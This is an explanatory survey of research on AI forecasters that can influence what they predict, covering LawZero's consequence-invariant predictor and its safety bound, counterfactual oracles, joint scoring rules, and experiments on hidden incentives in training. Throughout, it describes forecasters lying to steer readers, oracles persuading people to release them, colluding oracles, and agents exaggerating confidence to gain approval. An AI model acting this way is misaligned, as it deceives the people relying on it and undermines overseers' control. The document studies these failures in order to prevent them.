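P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σy and σx and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n)

The dataset records only past events, so σ leaves it unchanged. The numerator is therefore the prior probability of the relabelled event "y and x and D_n", which equals P_0(y and x and D_n) because σ preserves prior probabilities. By the same reasoning, the denominator equals P_0(x and D_n), so the ratio is P_n(y | x).

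The property does not guarantee accuracy, since a predictor that returns the same number for every question also has it. An untrained network will almost certainly lack it, because its random errors will favour some futures over others. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the requirement on training. Relabelling a predictor must not change its loss, and if training has some chance of turning predictor A into predictor B, it must have the same chance of turning the relabelled A into the relabelled B.

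An objective that is invariant under relabelling of events cannot reward a predictor for bringing about a favoured outcome. If two predictors are equally accurate, but one makes event E more likely and the other makes an equally probable event F more likely, an objective that rewards E would score the first higher. Swapping the labels E and F should then reverse the ranking, but an invariant objective must leave it unchanged. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an argument about one typical kind of violation, and they leave open exactly how the formal property relates to the plain rule against training on consequences.

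### A walk that follows its forecasts

Bengio and colleagues illustrate what the property can prevent with an example in which a marker starts at zero on a number line and moves one step up or down each round. Before each move, the predictor publishes its estimate of the chance of a step up. The true chance equals this estimate, except that it never falls below 25% or rises above 75%. Any estimate between those limits is accurate, so the predictor can steer the marker by choosing among accurate estimates.

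The table gives the forecast of a step up under three rules. Each rule has a perfect record, whatever it does to the marker.

| Marker's position | Rule that pulls to 5 | Rule that pulls to 0 | Rule that pulls to 5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 0 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| −8 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Consider a relabelling that reverses all the future randomness and replaces every published forecast q with 1 − q. Every step up becomes a step down, so position z becomes −z. If the prior treats q and 1 − q as equally likely forecasts, this mirror preserves it, and a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

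Q(up | z) = Q(down | −z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

The forecasts at 3 and −3 must therefore add up to 100%, and the forecast at zero must be 50%. The rule that pulls the marker to 5 doesn't meet this condition, because it gives 75% at both 3 and −3. No consequence-invariant predictor can push the marker towards 5, or any other point except zero, from every position on the line.

As Bengio and colleagues point out, the rule that pulls to zero passes the test because zero is its own mirror image. The rule in the last column also passes. It drives the marker away from zero and holds it near 5 or −5, with each side equally likely if the marker starts at zero. If the line measured political opinion, with zero as the centre, a predictor with this property could not favour the left or the right, but it could still push people to the centre or polarise them.

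A second example bends the line into a circle and adds a random offset to the starting position after deployment, so that zero is no longer special. If the circle has twelve positions, like the hours on a clock, a relabelling can shift the offset by any number of hours. A consequence-invariant predictor must then give the same forecast at every hour, so it cannot guide the marker to any particular hour, such as three o'clock.

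### How much depends on the prior

The result for the number line requires a prior under which q and 1 − q are equally likely forecasts. Suppose the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the published forecasts following the rule that pulls the marker to 5. The mirror would no longer preserve the prior, and the posterior would predict exactly those forecasts. That posterior would be consequence-invariant by the proof above, even though publishing its forecasts would pull the marker to 5.

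Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, arguing that any definition the posterior always satisfies must depend on the prior. They require a broad prior that favours causal models with short descriptions, and their argument excludes priors or datasets that somebody has built to steer the result. This is a reasonable limit for a proof, but it means an auditor has to examine the prior as well as the training code.

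The bank also lacks the number line's mirror symmetry. Swapping "run" with "no run" and q with 1 − q would work only if f(1 − q) = 1 − f(q) for every forecast. The chance of a run after a forecast of 40% is 35.5%, so symmetry would require a 64.5% chance after a forecast of 60%, but the actual chance is 60%. A failed bank and a surviving one also lead to very different futures. Other relabellings always exist, such as those that shuffle future noise, but they may not correspond to anything a person could ask about. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection grows with the number of relabellings that map an event to a separate event the predictor can be asked about. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

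The same difficulty explains why Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariance is not "a practical black-box test". To show a violation, an examiner has to produce a relabelling that moves the events in question and show that the predictor's answers change. This is easy for events on a number line but may be impossible for events in a town. Bengio and colleagues instead expect that designers can write an objective that has the property by construction. An auditor could at least check that no deployment results entered a training run, though this verifies the plain rule and not the formal property.

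### The safety bound

Training might still produce a harmful predictor by accident. To bound the chance of this, Bengio and colleagues ask designers to specify a harmful event, H. They count a predictor as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the log-odds of H over a whole deployment by more than a chosen limit. They compute these log-odds using the honest posterior P_n.

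They then sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when engineers initialise networks at random, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

By definition, the chance within each band is at most C × R, so the average over the bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, at most one training run in a million would yield a dangerous predictor.

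The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm occurs only if it passes 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

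When errors in a neural network share a cause, as they often do, the figure can be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude. For example, a predictor that returns 50% for every question estimates the same chance of harm whether or not the chatbot replies, so a guardrail that measures only the increase in that chance would pass all 10,000 replies. Engineers would never deploy such a poor predictor, but the example still matters because R is the worst case over all bands and the bound is meant to hold throughout training.

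In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues use geometry to argue that errors that enable harm are rare. They treat a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each query. Suppose 10,000 of a million queries matter for the harm, and the errors point in a random direction. On average, those 10,000 queries account for 1% of the total squared error. By the formula in the appendix, the chance that they account for 2% or more is below 10^−849. This assumes that all directions are equally likely. Bengio and colleagues accept that errors that enable harm may not be rare if they lie in directions where the loss barely changes.

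The argument for a small C is that training never receives a signal about the consequences of deployment, so it could favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. One proposed test is to compare predictors with similar losses and see whether their gradients, or other quantities that influence training, reveal which ones are dangerous. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

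The safety argument also depends on the honest posterior being safe behind the guardrail. Checking answers one at a time does not establish this, because many small increases in risk can add up. And because the posterior is used to determine what is dangerous, the bound does not protect against hazards the posterior misses.

The rarity of coordinated errors does little to protect the newspaper's depositors, because a single forecast can start a bank run and the 90% forecast is accurate. Their protection depends on the guardrail and on the scaffold's rule for choosing among accurate forecasts.

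### Goals that arise inside the network

A network might develop a goal even though training never rewarded the goal's consequences. Fornasiere and colleagues reply that training starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to encode a persistent goal, and that its target is a posterior that has none. During training, the objective would penalise a predictor that skewed its answers to serve a goal, because those answers would depart from the posterior. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor keeps no memory between queries, which makes it harder to carry out a plan over many answers.

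The penalty works only if the objective covers the questions on which the predictor would cheat. In theory it does, because it compares Q with P_n on every query, including hypothetical queries about future harm. But nobody can compute P_n exactly for a model of the whole world, so engineers would have to train against an approximation. A network could match this approximation wherever they check it and differ elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound to cover such cases, so whether the penalty works again depends on the sizes of C and R.

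Bengio and colleagues also want the system to show its reasoning. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements in ordinary language that might be relevant to a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. These estimates feed into the final answer, so an auditor could see if the answer depended on an odd assumption. They concede that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting what a model knows, since a network may have beliefs that it can't express in words. Its explanations could then be coherent but irrelevant, and fail to reveal a hidden goal.

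### Critiques and experiments

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues put forward the 2025 version of the proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, before the relabelling definition and the new bound existed. Most of the published objections concern that version, but some of them still apply.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines that proposal and a related 2025 paper, which bounds the chance of harm on the assumption that the system considers the true theory of the world among its candidates. The guarantee is void if that assumption is false, and the critique argues that checking it would amount to solving the original safety problem. The 2026 bound avoids the assumption by measuring danger with the posterior's own probabilities. The difficulty remains, however, because the posterior may not identify the relevant hazards, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems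 do not settle whether it does. The critique also objects that no theorem about training can stop someone from building an agent around the predictor. The 2026 paper explicitly leaves the safety of such agents for later work.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't learn the correct causal model without acting on the world or making causal assumptions. A commenter replies that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects. The 2026 design assumes this, and also that the same causal laws hold in the past and the future. Its dataset can also include experiments that other people performed. These features generally weaken the objection, but it still partly applies to performative forecasts, because a town's reaction to a new kind of forecast may be unlike anything in the records.

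According to the same critique, a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. In the 2026 design, the predictor returns probabilities instead of plans, and the guardrail can withhold those probabilities. A person could still propose building the agent and ask how likely it is to succeed.

In notes to an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that other critics think the approach may prove less sound in practice and arrive too late to matter. According to the notes, the biggest practical objection had until recently been that people want AI agents and this design does not provide one. Bengio has since extended the design and believes that the same predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July paper does not prove this, and it includes a warning that training the predictor itself on feedback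 from its actions would bring back the pressure that the design removes.

*AI Safety* (July 2026), a paper on assurance for whole AI systems, treats the predictor as one component that needs independent verification and operational controls. This is compatible with LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), whose safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse or isolated honest mistakes.

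The proposal still lacks experimental support. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no experiment with a consequence-invariant predictor. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could start sooner by fine-tuning an existing language model on the new objective and on data that attributes claims to their sources. Because the full design rules out starting from an existing model, a good result would support the training method without testing the argument about random initialisation.

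## Scoring forecasts so that influence does not pay

LawZero's design restricts what a predictor can learn from. Other researchers assume a forecaster will do whatever raises its score, so they look for a way to score forecasts that doesn't reward influencing people.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume, as a worst case, that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle from its restrictions, and that it would give that answer if doing so raised its reward. They propose a "counterfactual oracle", which would get no reward for such an answer.

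Each time this oracle answers a question, a random process decides whether anyone will see the answer. Usually people do, in which case the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before they read it. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, S. If F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

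I × S(F, o)

The oracle gets the most reward by reporting the value it expects F to have when nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer can't increase its reward, because people read the answer only when the reward is fixed at zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does. Only the second affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

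The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast. The petrol website's oracle would forecast 20%, which stops being accurate once drivers read it. The path-specific objective has the same problem.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 makes 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the network never received a reward for finding it.

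How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone deciding whether to issue a warning needs to know what will happen without one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks generally hope to prove the prediction false. A driver deciding when to buy fuel, however, needs a forecast that accounts for how other drivers will respond to reading it.

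The oracle also learns slowly, because only hidden answers produce a score. If the petrol website hid one weekend forecast in fifty, it would get about one scored forecast a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by hiding answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the forecasts depend on how well that model describes a world where nobody reads them.

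Other forecasters can undo the protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might expect this and forecast a world in which people read the second answer. Two newspapers that hid their forecasts independently would have a similar problem, since when one hid its forecast, depositors could usually still read the other's. The post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that the protection can fail even if an oracle only suspects that others exist. The oracle might publish a message that manipulates people into rewarding all oracles, in the hope that oracles elsewhere would do the same for it. This requires unusual reasoning, and the message would have to work before the other oracles' episodes ended.

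### A forecast for each action

A reader who plans to act on a forecast can ask what would happen under each available action. In the social distancing example, no single forecast of infections is accurate, but it is accurate to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it, whatever the policy makers decide. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if only the causal graph is known, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the graph makes the outcome independent of the forecast given the action. This holds, for instance, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

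Conditional forecasts work better for a small group of policy makers than for thousands of depositors, whose possible responses would be hard to list. These forecasts also give the forecaster a new reason to mislead, because they affect which action the reader takes.

Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses to introduce the problem. Action 1 leads to a good outcome with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, known as the logarithmic score. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

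If the forecaster is honest, the reader takes action 1 and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.693. If the forecaster says 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2, the reader takes action 2, and the expected score is

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The lie halves the reader's chance of a good outcome but raises the forecaster's score, because the outcome of action 2 is easier to predict. Nobody can expose the lie by checking the record, since the forecast for action 2 was accurate and the reader never tried action 1.

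Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the reader always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all actions and outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which outcomes are good. Boeken and colleagues proved a broader impossibility result that also covers readers who choose actions in other ways. Some readers might take the less predictable action whenever the forecasts are accurate, and then even the forecast for the action they take may be false.

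In Hudson's hospital example, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra intensive care. A forecaster that honestly reports both numbers gets the patients treated and has an expected squared error of 0.16. If it instead says that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds care, and the forecaster's expected squared error on its 90% forecast is only 0.09.

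### Changing how one forecaster is paid

The reader can remove the forecaster's reason to lie by choosing actions partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, divide the score by the probability with which the reader took the action. The score for an action taken one time in a hundred is therefore multiplied by a hundred. On average, the forecaster receives the sum of its scores for all the actions, which doesn't depend on the reader's probabilities. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest forecast scores −1.255 under this rule and the lie scores −1.479.

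Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can make forecasters strictly prefer to report what they believe only if every action has some chance of being taken. If the reader will never take action 2, two forecasters who disagree only about that action would expect the same score from any given pair of forecasts, one for each action. No scoring rule could then make each of them strictly prefer to report its own belief.

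Randomising therefore requires the hospital to deny some patients the care that would probably save them. Making bad actions rarer also makes the scores more extreme. If the reader takes action 2 only 1% of the time and it turns out well, an honest forecaster scores −139. Chen and colleagues show that the worst-case loss for whoever pays the forecasters grows without limit as the probabilities of these actions approach zero. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose each action, and that training an AI system this way takes more data as the probabilities shrink.

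*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomising decisions by scoring forecasts of a proxy that the decision maker can observe whichever action they take. This depends on finding a proxy that is informative about the actions not taken.

Another approach is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the reader. If a good outcome is worth 1, an honest forecaster in the two-action example earns 0.5 and a lying one earns 0.25. Under this payment alone, the forecaster doesn't need to give accurate probabilities, since any forecasts that lead the reader to action 1 earn the same. Boeken and colleagues therefore add an accuracy bonus smaller than the gap in value between any two actions. With a bonus of at most 0.2, the lying forecaster could earn no more than 0.45.

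This rewards the forecaster for influencing the reader, though in a direction the reader has chosen. It also requires the reader to state how much they value every outcome. Hudson points out that this is difficult in general, and that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the reader values or is able to report.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to remove the reward for predictability from the score. When the forecast is f and the event's true probability is p, the expected squared error is

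(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues penalise only the first. Under this rule, the petrol website's calming forecast of 0% receives a penalty of 0.04, while the accurate forecast of one third receives none.

The true probability is unknown, but the scorer can estimate the penalty from several outcomes that follow the same forecast. With an observed frequency r over n outcomes, the estimate

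(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

is correct on average for any n of two or more. A petrol station can supply these outcomes by repeating a forecast over several weekends. A particular bank usually fails only once, so the newspaper would need a group of similar banks whose depositors read the same number.

Forecasts can still tie under this penalty. The three accurate forecasts for the bank all have a penalty of zero. In the two-action example, the forecaster no longer gains by lying about action 1, but the lie still ties with honesty because the forecast for the action taken is accurate in both cases.

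### Two forecasters and one reader

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score them against each other. Each forecaster receives its own score under an ordinary proper scoring rule, minus the average of the others' scores:

joint score of i = s(i) − average of s(j) over all other forecasters j

Suppose two forecasters both say 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. If the reader takes action 2, each forecaster's ordinary score rises from −0.693 to −0.562, but each joint score stays at zero because the rival gains the same 0.131. This cancellation also removes any reward for making the world less predictable.

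The lie is also unstable. Suppose the reader considers only the most favourable forecast for each action. The table shows the first forecaster's expected joint score if both forecasters are honest about action 2.

| First forecaster's report for action 1 | Rival reports 50% | Rival reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | +0.223 |
| 20% | −0.223 | 0 |

If either forecaster reports 50%, the reader takes action 1 and the lie can be tested. A forecaster whose rival is lying can therefore win by telling the truth.

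Hudson's main theorem applies when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If the reader takes the action with the most favourable forecast, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can do better by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasts for that action are honest.

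The first step of the proof is to show that every forecaster expects a joint score of zero in equilibrium. With two forecasters, this is because either can secure zero by copying the other, and the two scores always add up to zero. If someone has made an action look better than the best action really is, the reader will take an action whose forecast is exaggerated. Another forecaster can then report the truth about that action without changing the reader's choice, since the reader listens only to the most favourable forecast. The honest forecaster would expect a score above zero, so this can't be an equilibrium. If someone has instead understated the best action, another forecaster can report the truth, get the reader to take that action, and again expect a positive score.

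Hudson proves that with two forecasters, the reader can average their forecasts instead of ignoring the less favourable one, provided the reader's preferences satisfy a standard condition of expected utility theory. With three or more, averaging can fail because one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest. The reader can instead pick a forecaster at random and follow its advice, which works for any number of forecasters.

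None of these rules gives forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about actions the reader won't take. The reader can get honest forecasts for more actions by randomising among those they consider acceptable. The hospital would then never have to take an action it considered terrible, whereas it might under Chen and colleagues' scheme.

A uniqueness theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only scores of this form can achieve these results whatever consistent preferences the reader has. Designers may add a term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports, since the forecaster being scored can't change it. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident.

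The reader also has to describe the actions in enough detail. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster can still affect which dish they order. Including every dish makes the list of options long, but Hudson shows that the diner can repeatedly divide the options in half and ask about each half, so a thousand dishes need only ten comparisons.

Joint scoring can also work with a single published forecast. Suppose the newspaper prints one system's forecast of a bank run, then asks a second system for a forecast and keeps it secret until the outcome is known. If the first system forecasts 100%, the true chance of a run is 94.6%, and the second system can expect to outscore it by forecasting 94.6%. The first system can avoid an expected loss only by giving a forecast that is accurate once printed. The score gives it no reason to prefer either 90% or 10%.

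In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles*, Heitzig (2026) proposes that the oracle report a set of values when its answer affects the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the set is an interval under an additional assumption, and it shrinks to a single number when the answer has no effect. The oracle would then no longer choose among accurate forecasts. However, depositors would learn very little from an interval of 10% to 90% for the bank.

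### Training with a joint score

Hudson tested joint scoring in an artificial environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. A simulated reader with randomly generated preferences usually took the actions that looked best, but sometimes others. Each training update took into account how the forecasts affected the reader's choice, so the forecaster could learn to manipulate the reader.

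One version of joint scoring compared the forecaster with a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

With an ordinary score, the forecaster became the most accurate about the action the reader took. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose, then fell sharply, while the reader's results stopped improving. The errors reinforced themselves because a forecaster that was badly wrong about an action had more to gain from making sure the reader avoided it. Under both versions of joint scoring, accuracy and the reader's results kept improving.

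A second experiment began with a forecaster that had already learned to manipulate the reader. Hudson compared joint scoring with removing the reader's choice from the training calculation, much as a stop-gradient does. Joint scoring against an identical copy had almost the same effect as removing the choice, because the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. The dropout version of joint scoring reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the choice did, and left the reader better off. Hudson suggests that when two forecasts differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the reader takes the action on which the forecasts differ, which helps correct old errors.

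Hudson repeated the experiments with a different scoring rule, more forecasters, averaged forecasts and prior training on historical data, and found no major changes. The experiments show that joint scoring can remove manipulation that an ordinary score rewards. They provide little evidence of how often manipulation would arise in practice, since Hudson built the opportunity to manipulate into the training. Joint scoring may be more useful where engineers can't remove this opportunity, for example if a model searches for high-scoring forecasts by itself.

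### When the forecasters are not equal

The theorem fails if one forecaster knows more than the other. Suppose an uninformed rival says 50% for both actions in Othman and Sandholm's example, and the reader averages the forecasts. If the informed forecaster is honest, the reader takes action 1 and both joint scores are zero. If the informed forecaster instead says 20% for action 1, the averages are 35% for action 1 and 37.5% for action 2, so the reader takes action 2. The rival's ordinary score is still −0.693, and the informed forecaster wins by 0.131. The rival can't correct the false forecast because it doesn't know the true probabilities.

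Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in markets that pay traders for improving on the previous forecast. A manager is choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance, while a trader believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. The trader can earn money by correcting the forecast for A, but only if the manager hires A. The trader therefore has a reason to push the forecast for B below 70%, even though B is the better choice.

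Using two copies of one model would give both forecasters the same information. But if each copy expects the other to match its answer, it expects a joint score of zero whatever answer it gives, so it has no reason to either lie or be honest. Hudson's dropout experiment tested only small random differences between forecasts, and extending the theorem to forecasters with different information remains an open problem.

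The theorem also assumes that forecasters influence the world only through their forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both give a candidate a 90% chance of winning an election. One secretly bribes the candidate to withdraw and changes its forecast to 1%. Under ordinary logarithmic scoring, this raises its expected score by about 0.3. Under joint scoring, the gain is about 2.3 because the rival's forecast is now badly wrong. Joint scoring removes the reward for influence that affects both forecasters equally, but it can increase the reward for influence that only one of them knows about.

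An AI agent with access to money or the internet might pay bribes to influence the outcome it is forecasting, which a system that can only issue forecasts can't do. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies a market in which two traders can each act to influence the event they are betting on. Such a market needs safeguards against the traders' actions as well as their reports.

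Collusion is less of a problem if the forecasters gain only from their scores. Joint scores always add up to zero, so if all the forecasters collude, they have no overall gain to split. The preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that cooperation can even help when the reader averages three or more forecasts. If one forecaster's lie would lead the reader to the wrong action, the others can together outweigh it and gain the points the liar loses.

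Forecasters may still collude to gain something other than a better score. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider two oracles that each supply five bits of a ten-bit answer. Each half might be harmless, but together they could form a message that persuades people to release both oracles. If nobody can check the first half before seeing the second, both oracles could gain from the message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose parts people can check one at a time.

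A forecaster can have an outside stake without an accomplice. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse AI agents that gain from being allowed to act but must first report their confidence to a person for approval. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success but needs to report at least 80% to be approved. Under squared error, exaggerating raises its expected penalty by only 0.01, so it will exaggerate if acting is worth more than that to it. Lovén and colleagues note that randomising with corrected scores can't fix this, because the designer can't rescale the agent's stake. They also show that the number of reports an overseer needs to detect an exaggeration grows at least with the inverse square of its size, so detecting one half as large takes roughly four times as many reports.

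## Experiments on when training produces influence-seeking

Joint scoring guards against a forecaster that will do whatever raises its score. Only experiments can show whether training produces such a forecaster, and the first controlled ones date from 2020.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduced the distinction between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. For example, if a news site grades its recommender on how well it predicts clicks, an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers is present. The incentive stays hidden if training never links a recommendation to the readers who later leave.

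If a recommender does not act to change its readers, its training may have hidden the incentive to do so, or the recommender may be too weak to act on it. To distinguish between these explanations, Krueger and colleagues built "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

Hudson lists four ways a forecaster could come to influence outcomes even if engineers never deliberately train it on the effects of its forecasts. The model may search among possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, either because engineers built it to or because it learned to. Selection may favour forecasters that influence outcomes, for example if customers abandon those with worse records. A model trained only on historical data may start to exploit its influence once it learns that people read its forecasts. And developers may build powerful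 models by a method other than gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network in small steps. The unit tests mainly examine selection, which is easy to reproduce with tiny learners.

### A forecast that removes the noise

In the first unit test, a learner makes two numerical predictions each round. It has no inputs, and both targets are random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, the first target is exactly zero in the next round.

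The loss is the squared error. The expected loss on the second target equals the target's variance plus the square of the prediction, so a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25. That prediction also removes the first target's variance from the next round's loss. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, the expected loss per round is 2 with accurate predictions and about 1.25 with the distorted ones.

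Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. Each update depends only on the current round's errors, and on average these updates move the second prediction towards zero. Training does not reward the learner for making the next round easier.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. This method trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly alters the learners' settings. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 has an easier first target, so it tends to have a lower loss and get copied. With large populations, learners often ended up making the distorted prediction, although the loss function had not changed.

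### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the second unit test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on this choice and on its choice in the previous round, which it can't observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues trained an agent in a game where cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Always cooperating earns 0 a round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Because the agent was trained only on its current reward, it should defect if it is truly myopic. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances, as a recommender might by changing its users' tastes.

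Krueger and colleagues found that agents trained without an outer loop (a second process that compares or adjusts learners as they train) almost always defected. Adding population-based training often led them to cooperate, especially with large populations (the sizes were 10, 100 and 1,000 agents) and short intervals between replacements. A larger population is more likely to include an agent that happens to cooperate a lot, and shorter intervals give the procedure more chances to copy that agent.

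One reason is that an outer loop can optimize over a longer horizon than the training inside it. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted each agent to raise its total reward over the last few rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when this total covered more than one round.

But population-based training led to some cooperation even when it compared agents after every round, using only that round's reward. The cause here seems to be that an agent's current and past choices are correlated. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

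In a worked example, Krueger and colleagues consider five cooperating agents, one of which starts to defect. The defector earns 0.5, so the procedure replaces one of the others with a copy of it. The copy also earns 0.5 in its first round, because the agent it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −0.5. In the next round, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the procedure starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

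The same correlation can mislead a learner that has no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which here estimates each action's average reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous choice were equally likely to be either action, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its last choice. When it switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 once and then −0.5 each round, until the estimate for defecting falls so low that the agent returns to cooperating.

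In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues highlight, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In ten of the thirty runs overall, the agent mostly cooperated, and the behaviour persisted in longer runs of 50,000 rounds. These failures depended on a starting point the researchers set by hand, which included one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5. Without it, the agents always learned to defect. The runs show that this correlation can undo myopia, but not how often it would do so in practice.

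Setting a system to value only its immediate reward is not enough to make it myopic. Even repeatedly keeping the best-scoring of several versions acts as an outer optimization loop.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment every round. Suppose 100 agents play in 100 copies of the prisoner's dilemma. When an agent cooperates in one copy and moves on, the next agent to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating raises a rival's score instead of the agent's own. As long as there are more copies than rounds between comparisons, no agent returns to a copy before the procedure compares their scores. Swapping also breaks the correlation, because each agent's reward depends on another agent's previous choice.

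With context swapping, both unit tests gave results close to those of ordinary training, and every Q-learning agent passed. The main exceptions were runs with small populations and short intervals. When the procedure compared ten agents after every round, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method assumes that the copies are similar and do not affect one another. To use it on forecasts of bank runs, newspapers in many similar towns would have to swap forecasting systems every day, and panic would have to not spread between towns.

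### A simulated news site

Context swapping did not help in Krueger and colleagues' larger simulation, a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When a reader visits, a small neural network predicts what they will click on, and the prediction determines which article appears at the top. Readers always become more interested in the topic of that article, and they become more likely to return if it suits their interests.

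Krueger and colleagues built this drift into the simulation to test whether selection would increase it. In 20 trials, they compared populations of 20 recommenders with and without population-based training. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. Higher accuracy might explain the extra drift, so they also compared equally accurate recommenders. Selection was associated with more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less drift when accuracy was low. They suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

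The copies of the news site begin with the same readers but soon diverge. Readers in one copy may come to prefer sport, while those in another prefer politics. The best recommendation then differs between copies, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the best myopic choice is always to defect. Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping mainly slowed learning when they used it without population-based training. When they combined the two, context swapping made no significant difference to the drift.

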